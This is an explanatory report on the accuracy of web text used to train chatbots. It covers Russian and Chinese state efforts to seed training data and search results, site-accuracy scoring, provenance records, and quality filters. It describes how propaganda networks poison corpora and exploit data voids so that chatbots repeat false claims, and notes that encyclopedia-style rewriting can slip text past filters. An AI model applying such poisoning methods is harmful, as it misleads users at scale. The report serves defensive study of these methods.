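Some governments are trying to influence chatbots in this way. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a count cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from Russia's Social Design Agency, which is under Western sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports that the documents include plans for Wikipedia-like sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, and for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany.

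Such pages can affect a chatbot through its training or through live search, when it looks up current web pages to answer a question. Cleaning the training data can help only with the first.

Propaganda does get into the raw material for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many corpora. The archive held 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from them, because the large open model it used was trained too early. That model did complete, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. But it could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so models do not necessarily learn what the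 archive contains. At least one developer has acted on the risk by removing the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from its training data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

The best evidence of an effect through training concerns ordinary state media, written for human readers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in a large open corpus matched text coordinated by the Chinese state. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. When they trained an open model on just 6,400 state-coordinated documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Commercial models also answer more favourably in Chinese than in English, and Messing, one of the researchers, found this pattern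 again in current models. That comparison cannot separate the effect of state media from the effects of other differences between Chinese and English text. Favourable coverage also need not contain false claims, so a fact-checker could approve much of it.

Most reports of chatbots repeating Russian propaganda concern live web search. The ratings company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticised NewsGuard's prompts as obscure and its methods as opaque. In the paper's own test of 416 answers, 5 percent supported false claims and 8 percent cited Pravda sites. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered, so the paper attributed the citations to gaps in search results rather than poisoned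 training data.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else. Both models repeated the claims in about 70 percent of answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of those answers, and Mistral did so in 20 percent. When asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, as Russian state media had falsely claimed in July 2026, Mistral sometimes said that it had and sometimes found no evidence for it. In a smaller test, GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. The number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one, but Claude agreed with the false claim in 13 answers, compared with 10 before, a difference too small to mean much.

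## Rating websites by accuracy and tracing where data came from

Checking claims one by one produces many false alarms, even in medicine. A developer could instead judge whole websites and give less weight to text from inaccurate ones. Search engines have long used links to rank pages, but links mostly reflect popularity. *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a 2015 paper by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, scored websites by the correctness of the facts they state.

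### Scoring sites and facts together

Dong and colleagues define a site's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for some fact is correct, so a site isn't penalized for stating few facts. No one has a list of correct facts covering the whole web, so the method uses the accuracy of sites to estimate which facts are true, and the estimated truth of facts to estimate how accurate sites are. It starts by assuming that every site is equally accurate and calculates how probable each stated fact is. It then sets each site's accuracy to the average probability of the facts on that site, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

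A site with accuracy A gets the weight nA/(1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong answers to a question. The method scores each answer by multiplying the weights of all sites that give it, and an answer that no site gives scores 1. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the answer's probability. Agreement between sites has a large effect on the probabilities because sites that make mistakes independently would rarely pick the same wrong answer.

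Suppose three sites describe Otterby. The council's site gives the population as 52,000 and says the bridge opened in 1931. The local newspaper also gives 52,000 but doesn't mention the bridge. A travel blog gives 40,000 and says the bridge opened in 1913. Each question has ten possible wrong answers, and each site starts with the paper's default accuracy of 0.8, so each site has a weight of 40.

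In the first round, 52,000 scores 40 × 40 = 1,600, while 40,000 scores 40 and the nine answers that nobody gave score 1 each. The probability of 52,000 is therefore 1,600/1,649, or 97 percent. The two dates for the bridge tie at 45 percent. The council's new accuracy is the average of 97 and 45 percent, and the blog's is the average of 2 and 45 percent. In the second round, these accuracies give the council a weight of about 24 and the blog about 3, which breaks the tie.

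| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the council's site | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of the newspaper | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy of the travel blog | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Probability that the population is 52,000 | | 97% | 99.8% |
| Probability that the bridge opened in 1931 | | 45% | 67% |
| Probability that the bridge opened in 1913 | | 45% | 8% |

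No other site confirmed the council's date for the bridge. It comes out ahead because the newspaper agrees with the council about the population.

### Misread pages

Software first has to extract the facts from the pages. Dong and colleagues used 16 programs that turn sentences into triplets such as "Barack Obama / nationality / USA". These programs often misread sentences. For example, a program that infers nationality from the phrase "A, the president of B" will be right about a head of state but wrong about the president of a company. The team's earlier work had found that such misreadings were far more common than errors on the pages themselves.

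The paper gives an example with eight pages and five programs. Four pages say that Obama is American, two say that he is Kenyan, and two don't mention his nationality. The programs make so many mistakes that they report each nationality 12 times, so counting reports would produce a tie.

The method therefore first estimates whether each page states what a program reported. A report is strong evidence that the page states a fact if the program rarely invents facts, and the absence of a report is strong evidence against it if the program rarely misses them. On one of the two pages that list Obama as Kenyan, a single poor program reported "USA" and three better ones did not, so the method puts the probability that the page states "USA" below one in 10,000. After such misreadings are removed, four pages list Obama as American and two as Kenyan, and the estimated probability that he is American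 is 99.5 percent. The method estimates the reliability of the programs in the same loop as the accuracy of the sites, so that a site does not lose credit for a program's mistake.

### How well it worked on the web

Dong and colleagues ran the method on 2.8 billion triplets from more than 2 billion pages on 26 million sites. On over a billion of those pages, the programs found only one triplet. The method needed at least five correctly extracted triplets to score a source, so it could score only about 6 percent of the pages (119 million) and 22 percent of the sites (5.6 million).

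The team hand-checked ten facts from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9 for accuracy, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial (a site about Hindi films stating that the films are in Hindi), irrelevant to the site's topic or misread, not because they were wrong. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure, scaled here from 0 to 1. Conversely, of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. But the team hand-checked only high scorers, so nobody knows how many accurate sites received low scores.

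The low coverage is a serious limitation for a training corpus. The programs could read only fixed relationships, such as nationality and date of birth, and a site that lists actors' birthdays correctly may still be wrong about vaccines.

### Copied errors and wrong majorities

The calculation assumes that sites make their mistakes independently. If the Otterby newspaper had copied its population figure from the travel blog, then after two rounds the blog would have an accuracy of 0.83 and the council 0.04. The wrong date for the bridge would have a probability of 67 percent, although nobody copied the date. Dong and colleagues knew about this problem. Methods for detecting copying existed, but the team wrote that scaling them to billions of sources remained an open problem.

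A majority can also be wrong without copying, for instance because most pages are old. If seventy pages give Otterby's old population and thirty give the new one, and all start with a weight of 40, the first round favors the old number by a factor of 40⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁴. The method then lowers its accuracy ratings for the thirty up-to-date pages, even though they are right. In a corpus, it would down-weight the pages that could correct the others.

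One remedy is to set each site's starting accuracy using a trusted reference, instead of starting every site at the same value. When the team used Freebase, a public database of facts, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. But Freebase also supplied more than half of the answer key for that test, so the improvement partly reflects agreement with Freebase. The method works best when people have already established many of the facts.

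### Credibility ratings of web domains

Organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rate news sites by having people read them. New sites now appear faster than people can rate them, so researchers have tried to automate the work. The simplest way is to ask a language model about the site by name, but this works poorly. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, cite an audit of nine models whose ratings correlated at 0.79 with each other but only at about 0.50 with experts' ratings. They also asked Google's Gemma 3 about gooddaytemple.com, which MBFC rates low. The model rated it medium and described a made-up Californian charity with a published address and a four-star rating.

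Their own system, published in July 2026, is not given the site's name. A language model reads each article, compares it with Google search results, and labels it factual, mixed or misleading. It also checks for political bias, propaganda and deceptive headlines. Recent articles count for more, and an article from the year before the newest one gets half the weight. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the weighted totals, then rates the site's credibility as low, medium or high.

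Eldifrawi and colleagues tested the system on 300 domains, 100 at each rating level, with 25,141 articles. It gave the right rating 88.4 percent of the time, or 83.4 percent when all articles counted equally. GPT-5.5, given the site's name and up to five articles, was right 58.9 percent of the time, and guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time. On 60 domains whose articles were published after the system's language model was released, accuracy was 92 percent, and all five mistakes were off by one level. Knowledge-Based Trust would work poorly on such new sites because it needs several facts that other sites also state.

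Most mistakes involved sites with few articles. The data included only one Fox News article, which was neutral and factual, so the system rated the site high, while MBFC rates it low. In the part of the data the team examined for errors, the system made no mistakes on sites with eight or more articles.

A rating counts as "right" here if it matches MBFC's. MBFC supplied every label used to build and test the decision tree, so if it misjudges some kind of site, the system will learn the same misjudgement and the test will count it as correct. MBFC's ratings correlate at 0.81 with NewsGuard's, so they reflect more than one group's taste, but the two may share standards and blind spots. The team also had three postgraduate students judge 100 articles, and they largely agreed with the language model. This supports the model's labels for articles but doesn't test MBFC's ratings of sites.

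A developer who filtered a corpus this way would in effect let one organisation decide which sites are credible. Rating whole sites is also very coarse. Facebook and the blogging platform Medium each have a single rating in the data, covering the work of an enormous number of writers.

### Audits of dataset records

Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who wrote it and how it has changed. Unlike a rating, this record can be correct even when nobody knows whether the text is true. Most of the evidence about how well developers keep these records comes from audits of dataset licences, which set out how others may use the data.

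The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, began by auditing 1,858 text datasets used in post-training. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the licences listed on three hosting sites with what the datasets' creators had written. The sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. Tracing each dataset back to its creators reduced the share with no known licence to about 31 percent. Some listed licences were also wrong. The creators of 432 datasets had restricted them to non-commercial or academic use, but Hugging Face, the largest of these sites for AI, listed 122 of them as open to commercial use. People who upload data often confuse the licence for a project's code with the licence for its data.

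More important for accuracy, records of the original sources often disappeared as developers combined datasets into larger collections. To identify the sources, volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers. Even then, they could describe the sources of 7 percent of the datasets only as "undisclosed" web pages.

The group later extended the audit to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that for more than 55 percent of the content, the dataset's licence conflicted with the terms of its sources. One reason was the rapid growth of text generated by language models, whose makers often forbid its use in competing products. The most common source of such datasets was "ChatGPT, version unspecified". If one version of ChatGPT regularly got certain facts wrong, nobody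 could now work out which of these datasets contain its mistakes.

Recent audits suggest that the records have not improved much. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5 percent of the datasets they examined, all labelled with licences that allow almost any use, lacked the licence text that makes the label valid. Only 28 percent of the models trained on datasets with complete paperwork passed on the notice crediting the datasets' creators. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1 percent of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

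A complete record would establish a dataset's origin and terms of use but would not make its contents more accurate, since a collection of medical myths can have a valid licence. These audits also mainly cover post-training datasets and models that people share openly, so they give little idea of how large companies document their pretraining corpora.

### Signed content credentials

A record kept separately from a text is easy to lose or falsify. A content credential is a signed record attached to the file. The main standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, software combines statements about the file, such as who made it, when, and with what tool, into one document and signs it with the publisher's cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature, and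 the check will fail if the file or the statements have been changed.

If the Otterby council signs a page that gives the population as 52,000, a reader can confirm that the page came from the holder of the council's key and that nobody has altered it since. A forger who changes the number to 25,000 cannot produce a matching signature. But if the council publishes a wrong number, the signature is just as valid. C2PA (2025) says that credentials don't establish whether even the provenance data is "true", only whether it is well formed and untampered with, so a publisher can sign a false date or author's name.

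The European Broadcasting Union (2025) sees two halves to the fight against disinformation: signing content and giving journalists better tools to check its claims.

Credentials started with images and video. Text is harder because people copy it without the file that holds the record. Version 2.4 of the standard includes a way to hide the record in the text itself, using invisible characters. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software package, implements this method and reports that the characters survive copying and pasting. Programs that clean web pages for training may well remove them, and a rewrite by another model always will. For now, very little of a typical corpus is likely to carry a credential, so a developer who kept only signed text would have almost nothing to train on.

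### Tracing an answer back to training text

Tracing can also start from a model's answer and work back to the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Olmo models, whose training data is public. It uses an index of 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that follows it. Software can then find a phrase without reading the whole corpus, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

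OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of a model's answer that appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, about five for every hundred tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks these documents by how closely they match the whole conversation. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer. When a model said that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open a training document with the same words and see which website it came from.

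A match shows that certain words were in the corpus. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matched documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. If a model gives Otterby's population as 40,000, OLMoTrace may find that number on seventy pages, all out of date. The model may also have learned a fact from pages that worded it differently. Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but they require far too much computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

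Changing a few words is enough to break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a method designed to handle such changes. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions. Of the words that matched training text, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning and about 1 percent in its final decision.

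### Correcting errors once someone finds them

Provenance records are most valuable when nobody can tell in advance whether a claim is true. Suppose a developer trains a model before Otterby's new census comes out. No checker could have flagged 40,000 as the town's population, because it was still the latest official number. When a user later reports the mistake, a developer with good records can trace the answer to seventy pages, see that all of them date from before the census, and mark or correct them before the next training run. Without those records, the developer would have to search the corpus for 40,000, which may also be the correct population of another town.

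Records of origin would also help with the copying problem in Knowledge-Based Trust. If they show that the newspaper took its figure from the blog, the two count as one source. In the reversed example, this lowers the first-round probability of the wrong population from 97 to 45 percent. Developers can also use these records to remove a source without refuting each of its claims. The developers of TildeOpen could remove the Pravda network because they knew which sites their text came from.

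Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, argue that mistakes in choosing data last a long time, because methods for making a trained model forget something are unreliable and can damage its other abilities. They also argue that records become much harder to reconstruct as datasets change hands. Part of the record-keeping takes almost no effort, since Common Crawl already stores each page's address and collection time, and a developer only has to keep them. This would also let the developer show the model a source label during training, as LawZero's proposal requires.

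However, someone who has only a page's address and date can't tell where its author got a number, and so can't recognise seventy copies of one mistake. Longpre and colleagues note that disclosing sources can invite lawsuits, which also gives companies a reason to keep them secret. That incentive is one argument for requiring disclosure by law. Longpre and colleagues warn that strict standards could favour large companies over small ones and give a false sense of security.

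Correcting errors after training also comes too late for some purposes. Somebody has to notice the error first, and people are least likely to notice errors that are widely believed. The model will keep giving the wrong answer until the developer trains a new one, unless post-training or live search overrides it. This delay hardly matters for an outdated population figure, but a patient who follows false advice about a drug may be harmed before anyone traces the error.

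## Filtering web text for quality

Most developers use quality filters rather than checking claims or rating websites for accuracy. These filters are programs that score web pages, usually on style or educational value, and discard the low scorers. Two public corpora show in detail how this works. Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran a large comparison of ways to choose training data and built DCLM-Baseline from the best of them. Developers still use the filters behind both corpora. The web text for *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, had to pass one and then the other.

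### From web page to corpus

Both corpora start from Common Crawl, and the first step is extraction, which separates a page's text from its code, menus and adverts. Common Crawl offers its own plain-text version, but this keeps many of the menus. Li and colleagues trained models on text from three extraction programs, including Common Crawl's, and tested them on 22 language tasks, scored so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. Training on Common Crawl's version gave a score of 20.7, and training on text from the other two programs gave about 24.

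Penedo and colleagues then dropped adult sites, pages not in English and very repetitive pages, which left 36 trillion tokens. Next they removed duplicates, using software that compares the five-word sequences in two pages and has a 77 percent chance of matching pages that are 75 percent similar. When they removed duplicates across all 96 of Common Crawl's snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them hardly improved. In an old snapshot, the surviving pages were worse than the deleted ones, with more adverts and lists of keywords. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens.

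This step does little to remove popular errors. A page that appears in every snapshot can stay in the corpus 96 times. A falsehood retold in different words is not a duplicate, so seventy pages that each give Otterby's old population in a different sentence would all survive.

FineWeb then applies simple rules that drop a page if no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 percent. They catch menus and spam, but would probably also drop a page that consists of a census table. The finished dataset has 15 trillion tokens.

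### What the classifiers prefer

The last step is a classifier, a small model that learns from examples which pages to keep. For FineWeb-Edu, the larger model Llama 3 scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching schoolchildren. The classifier learned to imitate those scores, and the team kept the pages it scored 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb.

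Under its instructions, Llama 3 awards points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear style and freedom from advertising. None of the five criteria covers whether the text is true. A page that presents information "in a disorganized manner and incoherent writing style" fits the description for the second point, so it will normally score below the cut-off of 3.

The DCLM classifier is simpler and uses only the words and pairs of words on a page. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary web pages, and half were examples of good text, made up of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the 10 percent of pages that most resembled the good examples. The final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of 240 trillion.

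They chose these examples because the examples led to better models. In a test with 7-billion-parameter models, using the instructions and Reddit posts as the good examples led to a score of 41.0 on the 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 using Wikipedia. In smaller models, keeping the 20 percent of pages with the highest PageRank gave worse results than using no classifier. Human judgements of quality also helped little in finding useful training text.

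A travel site might have a tidy article called "Otterby for young explorers" that gives the population as 40,000, explains what a census is and tells the story of the dog in the bridge as fact. Under a photograph elsewhere, a resident has written "52k now not 40, went up last census, dog thing is rubbish btw". The article would probably pass both filters and the comment fail both. Changing 40,000 to 52,000 in the article would hardly affect its score, because the DCLM classifier's input would be almost the same words and the FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on scores for teaching value rather than accuracy.

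Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the effect of style in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 to 7 percent of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance. The rewriting had a larger average effect on two other classifiers. The model may have changed some content by mistake, so the figures are approximate. But they suggest that a propagandist could get more text past such filters by imitating an encyclopedia, for example with Wikipedia-like sites such as those planned by Russia's Social Design Agency.

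### The *Pretrainer's Guide*

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, shows why developers adopted quality filters. The researchers trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and varied the age of the text, its sources and the filters. The quality filter, which Google had used for its PaLM models, favoured text that resembled books and Wikipedia. The toxicity filter was Perspective, a program that detects insults, threats and obscenity. The researchers also reversed each filter, so that it removed the best or the least toxic text.

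The table shows some of the results for C4, a public web corpus. The last column gives the average change in performance on question-answering tests, relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

| Text removed | Text kept | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, lenient cut-off | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, stricter cut-off | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
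| Most toxic, lenient cut-off | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic, stricter cut-off | 76% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Removing low-quality text improved the models' performance even though it left them less to learn from, but it also made them more likely to write toxic text. Removing toxic text made the models write less of it, but they answered questions less well and became worse at recognising toxicity. The quality filter may have increased toxic output because it favoured books, which contain more profanity and sex than most of the corpus. This cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output.

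The quality filter gave low scores to PubMed papers and other academic writing, so applying it to a whole corpus could remove some of the most carefully checked text. Yet the filter improved question-answering most in academic and biomedical subjects. Developers therefore cannot predict how the filter will affect performance on a subject from the scores it gives that subject's texts.

The study also found that models trained on web text from 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022 did worse on tests from other years, whether earlier or later. Further training on examples from the test's year did not remove the disadvantage. Newer web text may therefore help a model with Otterby's current population while making it worse at questions about the town's past.

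### Training without a filter

These experiments used small models, and later work suggests that strict filtering becomes less useful as the amount of training increases. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested this on images with captions. With little training, keeping only the top 10 to 20 percent of the data worked best and keeping 40 percent worked worst. The order reversed with 20 times as much training, because under strict filtering the model trained on the same few good examples repeatedly.

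In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto went further and compared filtered text with unfiltered text. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and used them to train models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, usually passing over the same text many times. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The most lenient filter kept about half the tokens, and the full DCLM process kept 2.1 percent.

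With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the raw text than on any filtered version. The 15-million-parameter model did worse with the raw text than with most of the filtered versions and showed no sign of catching up. The DCLM version contained only about 14 million tokens, so the team also tried one with 100 million, but the raw text still gave better results.

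The team then added junk to the sample, some of it random strings of letters and some of it real web pages with their words shuffled. The junk made small models worse, but the harm faded as models grew. After enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages making up two thirds of its data than without them. A shuffled page still shows which words appear together, such as "France", "capital" and "Paris".

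The main test measured how well the models predicted unseen text from three cleaned or model-written collections, one of them FineWeb-Edu. The team also used three easy benchmarks on physical common sense, social situations and elementary science. None of these tests measures truthfulness or honesty, so a model could do well on all of them and still score poorly on TruthfulQA.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because different resources were scarce in the experiments. In one of Li and colleagues' standard settings, a model trains on 138 billion tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion, so a filter can discard 98 percent of the pool and still leave enough text for a single pass. The scarce resource is computation, and each page of spam used in training takes the place of a better page.

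Good text is scarce in Mohri and colleagues' experiments. A training run of 10 billion tokens passes over the whole 670-million-token sample about 15 times, but over one of the filtered versions, which has only 87 million tokens, about 115 times. By then the model learns very little from another pass, while even a poor page may contain something new. Larger models also have more capacity to learn junk separately from everything else.

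Developers of the largest models still mostly have too little computation for unfiltered text to be the better choice. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in the DCLM pool would beat training on text selected by one standard set of filtering rules at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They extrapolated from samples no more than 1/24,000 the size of the pool, and the estimate covers only those rules, not the stricter classifiers. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computation is limited.

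### Whether quality filters reduce factual errors

A model can learn to treat random letters as a separate kind of text because they look different from ordinary prose, but a well-written false statement looks the same as a true one. Mohri and colleagues accept this, and expect that a model will learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. A large model's tolerance of junk is therefore weak evidence that it can tolerate falsehoods.

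They argue that such falsehoods are rare in Common Crawl. To check, they searched for pages related to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, 5.89 supported it and none contradicted it. These results are encouraging, but the team chose subjects whose rare keywords made pages easy to find, and vaccines, elections and wars attract far more misinformation than college biology does.

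The paper's appendix gives a simple condition for when a filter makes a model more accurate. Suppose a share p of the relevant pages give the right answer. Let r be the share of wrong pages that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right pages that it keeps. If the model copies the frequencies in its data, it will give the right answer with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)r).

For Otterby, p is 30 percent. A filter that keeps a tenth of the outdated pages and a tenth of the current ones leaves the probability of the right population at 30 percent, even though it removes nine tenths of the pages. If it keeps a fifth of the current pages and a tenth of the outdated ones, the probability rises to 46 percent. If it keeps a fifth of the outdated pages and a tenth of the current ones, perhaps because the outdated ones come from polished travel guides, the probability falls to 18 percent. Filtering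 for good writing therefore raises the probability only if well-written pages are more often right than badly written pages *about the same question*.

It is reasonable to expect that well-written text is often accurate, because teachers and encyclopedia editors care about accuracy as well as style, and rumours tend to spread in casual writing. But companies and governments can pay good writers to produce misleading text. No published study appears to have directly measured how a quality filter changes the number of factual errors a model makes.

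Benchmark results are only indirect evidence of whether a filter removes falsehoods. Penedo and colleagues trained one model on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, with 350 billion tokens each. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37 percent on MMLU, compared with 33 for the FineWeb model, and 57 percent on ARC, a test of school science, compared with 46. It had clearly learned more of the material on these tests. But the scores don't show whether that was because its training data contained more science lessons or fewer falsehoods.

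*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest thing to a filter for truth. It had GPT-4.1 mini compare pairs of web texts on several qualities, including factual accuracy, which it defined as correctness, precision, consistency and a lack of unsupported claims. A smaller model learned to predict these judgements and scored 322 million documents from a version of FineWeb-Edu. This took about 72 hours on 32 processors and cost far less than searching the web for each claim would have. But GPT-4.1 mini judged the texts without looking anything up, so its preferences may partly reflect how plausible each text sounded.

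The team kept documents that scored above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, about 16 percent of the total. A model with about a billion parameters trained on these documents averaged 39.0 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.1 percent for one trained on ordinary FineWeb-Edu. The team also accidentally trained a model on data chosen with a looser standard for accuracy and a stricter one for structure, and it scored 39.6 percent. The team trained each version only once, so these differences may be partly due to chance. The team did not test a filter for accuracy alone or measure how often the models stated falsehoods.

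### Which people the filters remove

Filters also change whom a corpus describes. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five Common Crawl samples of about 103,000 documents each. They linked the names in these documents to a database of 10.8 million people, and sorted the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a group that includes ethnic minorities in Western countries. They counted how many mentions of each group each filter removed.

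Five of the filters target harmful language. The one with the largest effect, a list of forbidden words first used for C4, removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. For post-colonial women and men, the figures were 3.0 and 1.6 percent. The other four each removed less than 1 percent of mentions in any group, but they too usually removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. There was no consistent difference between Western and post-colonial people.

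Part of the gap reflects what these filters are meant to remove, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. But the filters remove sentences because of the words in them, and a true statement about a woman's career can contain the same words as an insult.

The two quality filters had the opposite effect on mentions of men and women. One, trained to prefer pages like those in Wikipedia, removed 15.1 percent of mentions of Western men and 12.7 percent of mentions of Western women. It also kept more than 90 percent of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 85 percent of all sentences. This fits the finding in the *Pretrainer's Guide* that quality filtering can make a model's output more toxic.

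Quality filters can also disadvantage whole dialects. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on two sets of tweets. On tweets in African American English, perplexity was 247 for models trained on FineWeb and 575 for those trained on FineWeb-Edu. On the comparison set, labelled "white", the figures were 99 and 192. The larger increase for African American English suggests that the FineWeb-Edu classifier removed an especially large share of text in that dialect, presumably including many true statements.

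## Adding toxic text and removing dangerous text

A quality filter changes many things about a corpus at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the model. Some researchers have instead added or removed one kind of text and kept the rest the same. Their results seem to conflict on whether developers should delete harmful text. Training on abusive forum posts made models easier to detoxify afterwards, which suggests that developers should keep some of it. But models trained without text related to biological weapons knew much less about the subject, even after further training on it.

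### Training on 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained Olmo models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the training text. Every model got the same amount of C4, so a loss of clean text cannot explain the results.

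The idea behind the experiment is that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The team defined the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 means that it shares one completely. If the direction for insults lies close to the direction for slang, suppressing insults will also damage the model's slang.

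The team first trained a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the team added examples. A corpus with very little toxic text might therefore leave toxicity entangled with unrelated concepts.

In the Olmo models, the team tested this indirectly with linear probes, which classified statements as toxic or harmless using the activations of one small component at a time. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in the one trained without any. But probes reached high accuracy on more components, and those are the ones that matter for steering. Steering shifts the activations of chosen components, here 30, away from toxicity as the model generates text.

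The team then had the models continue prompts from two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with the toxicity detector Perspective. The table compares models trained on C4 alone with models whose training text was 10 percent 4chan.

| Detoxifying method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
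|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

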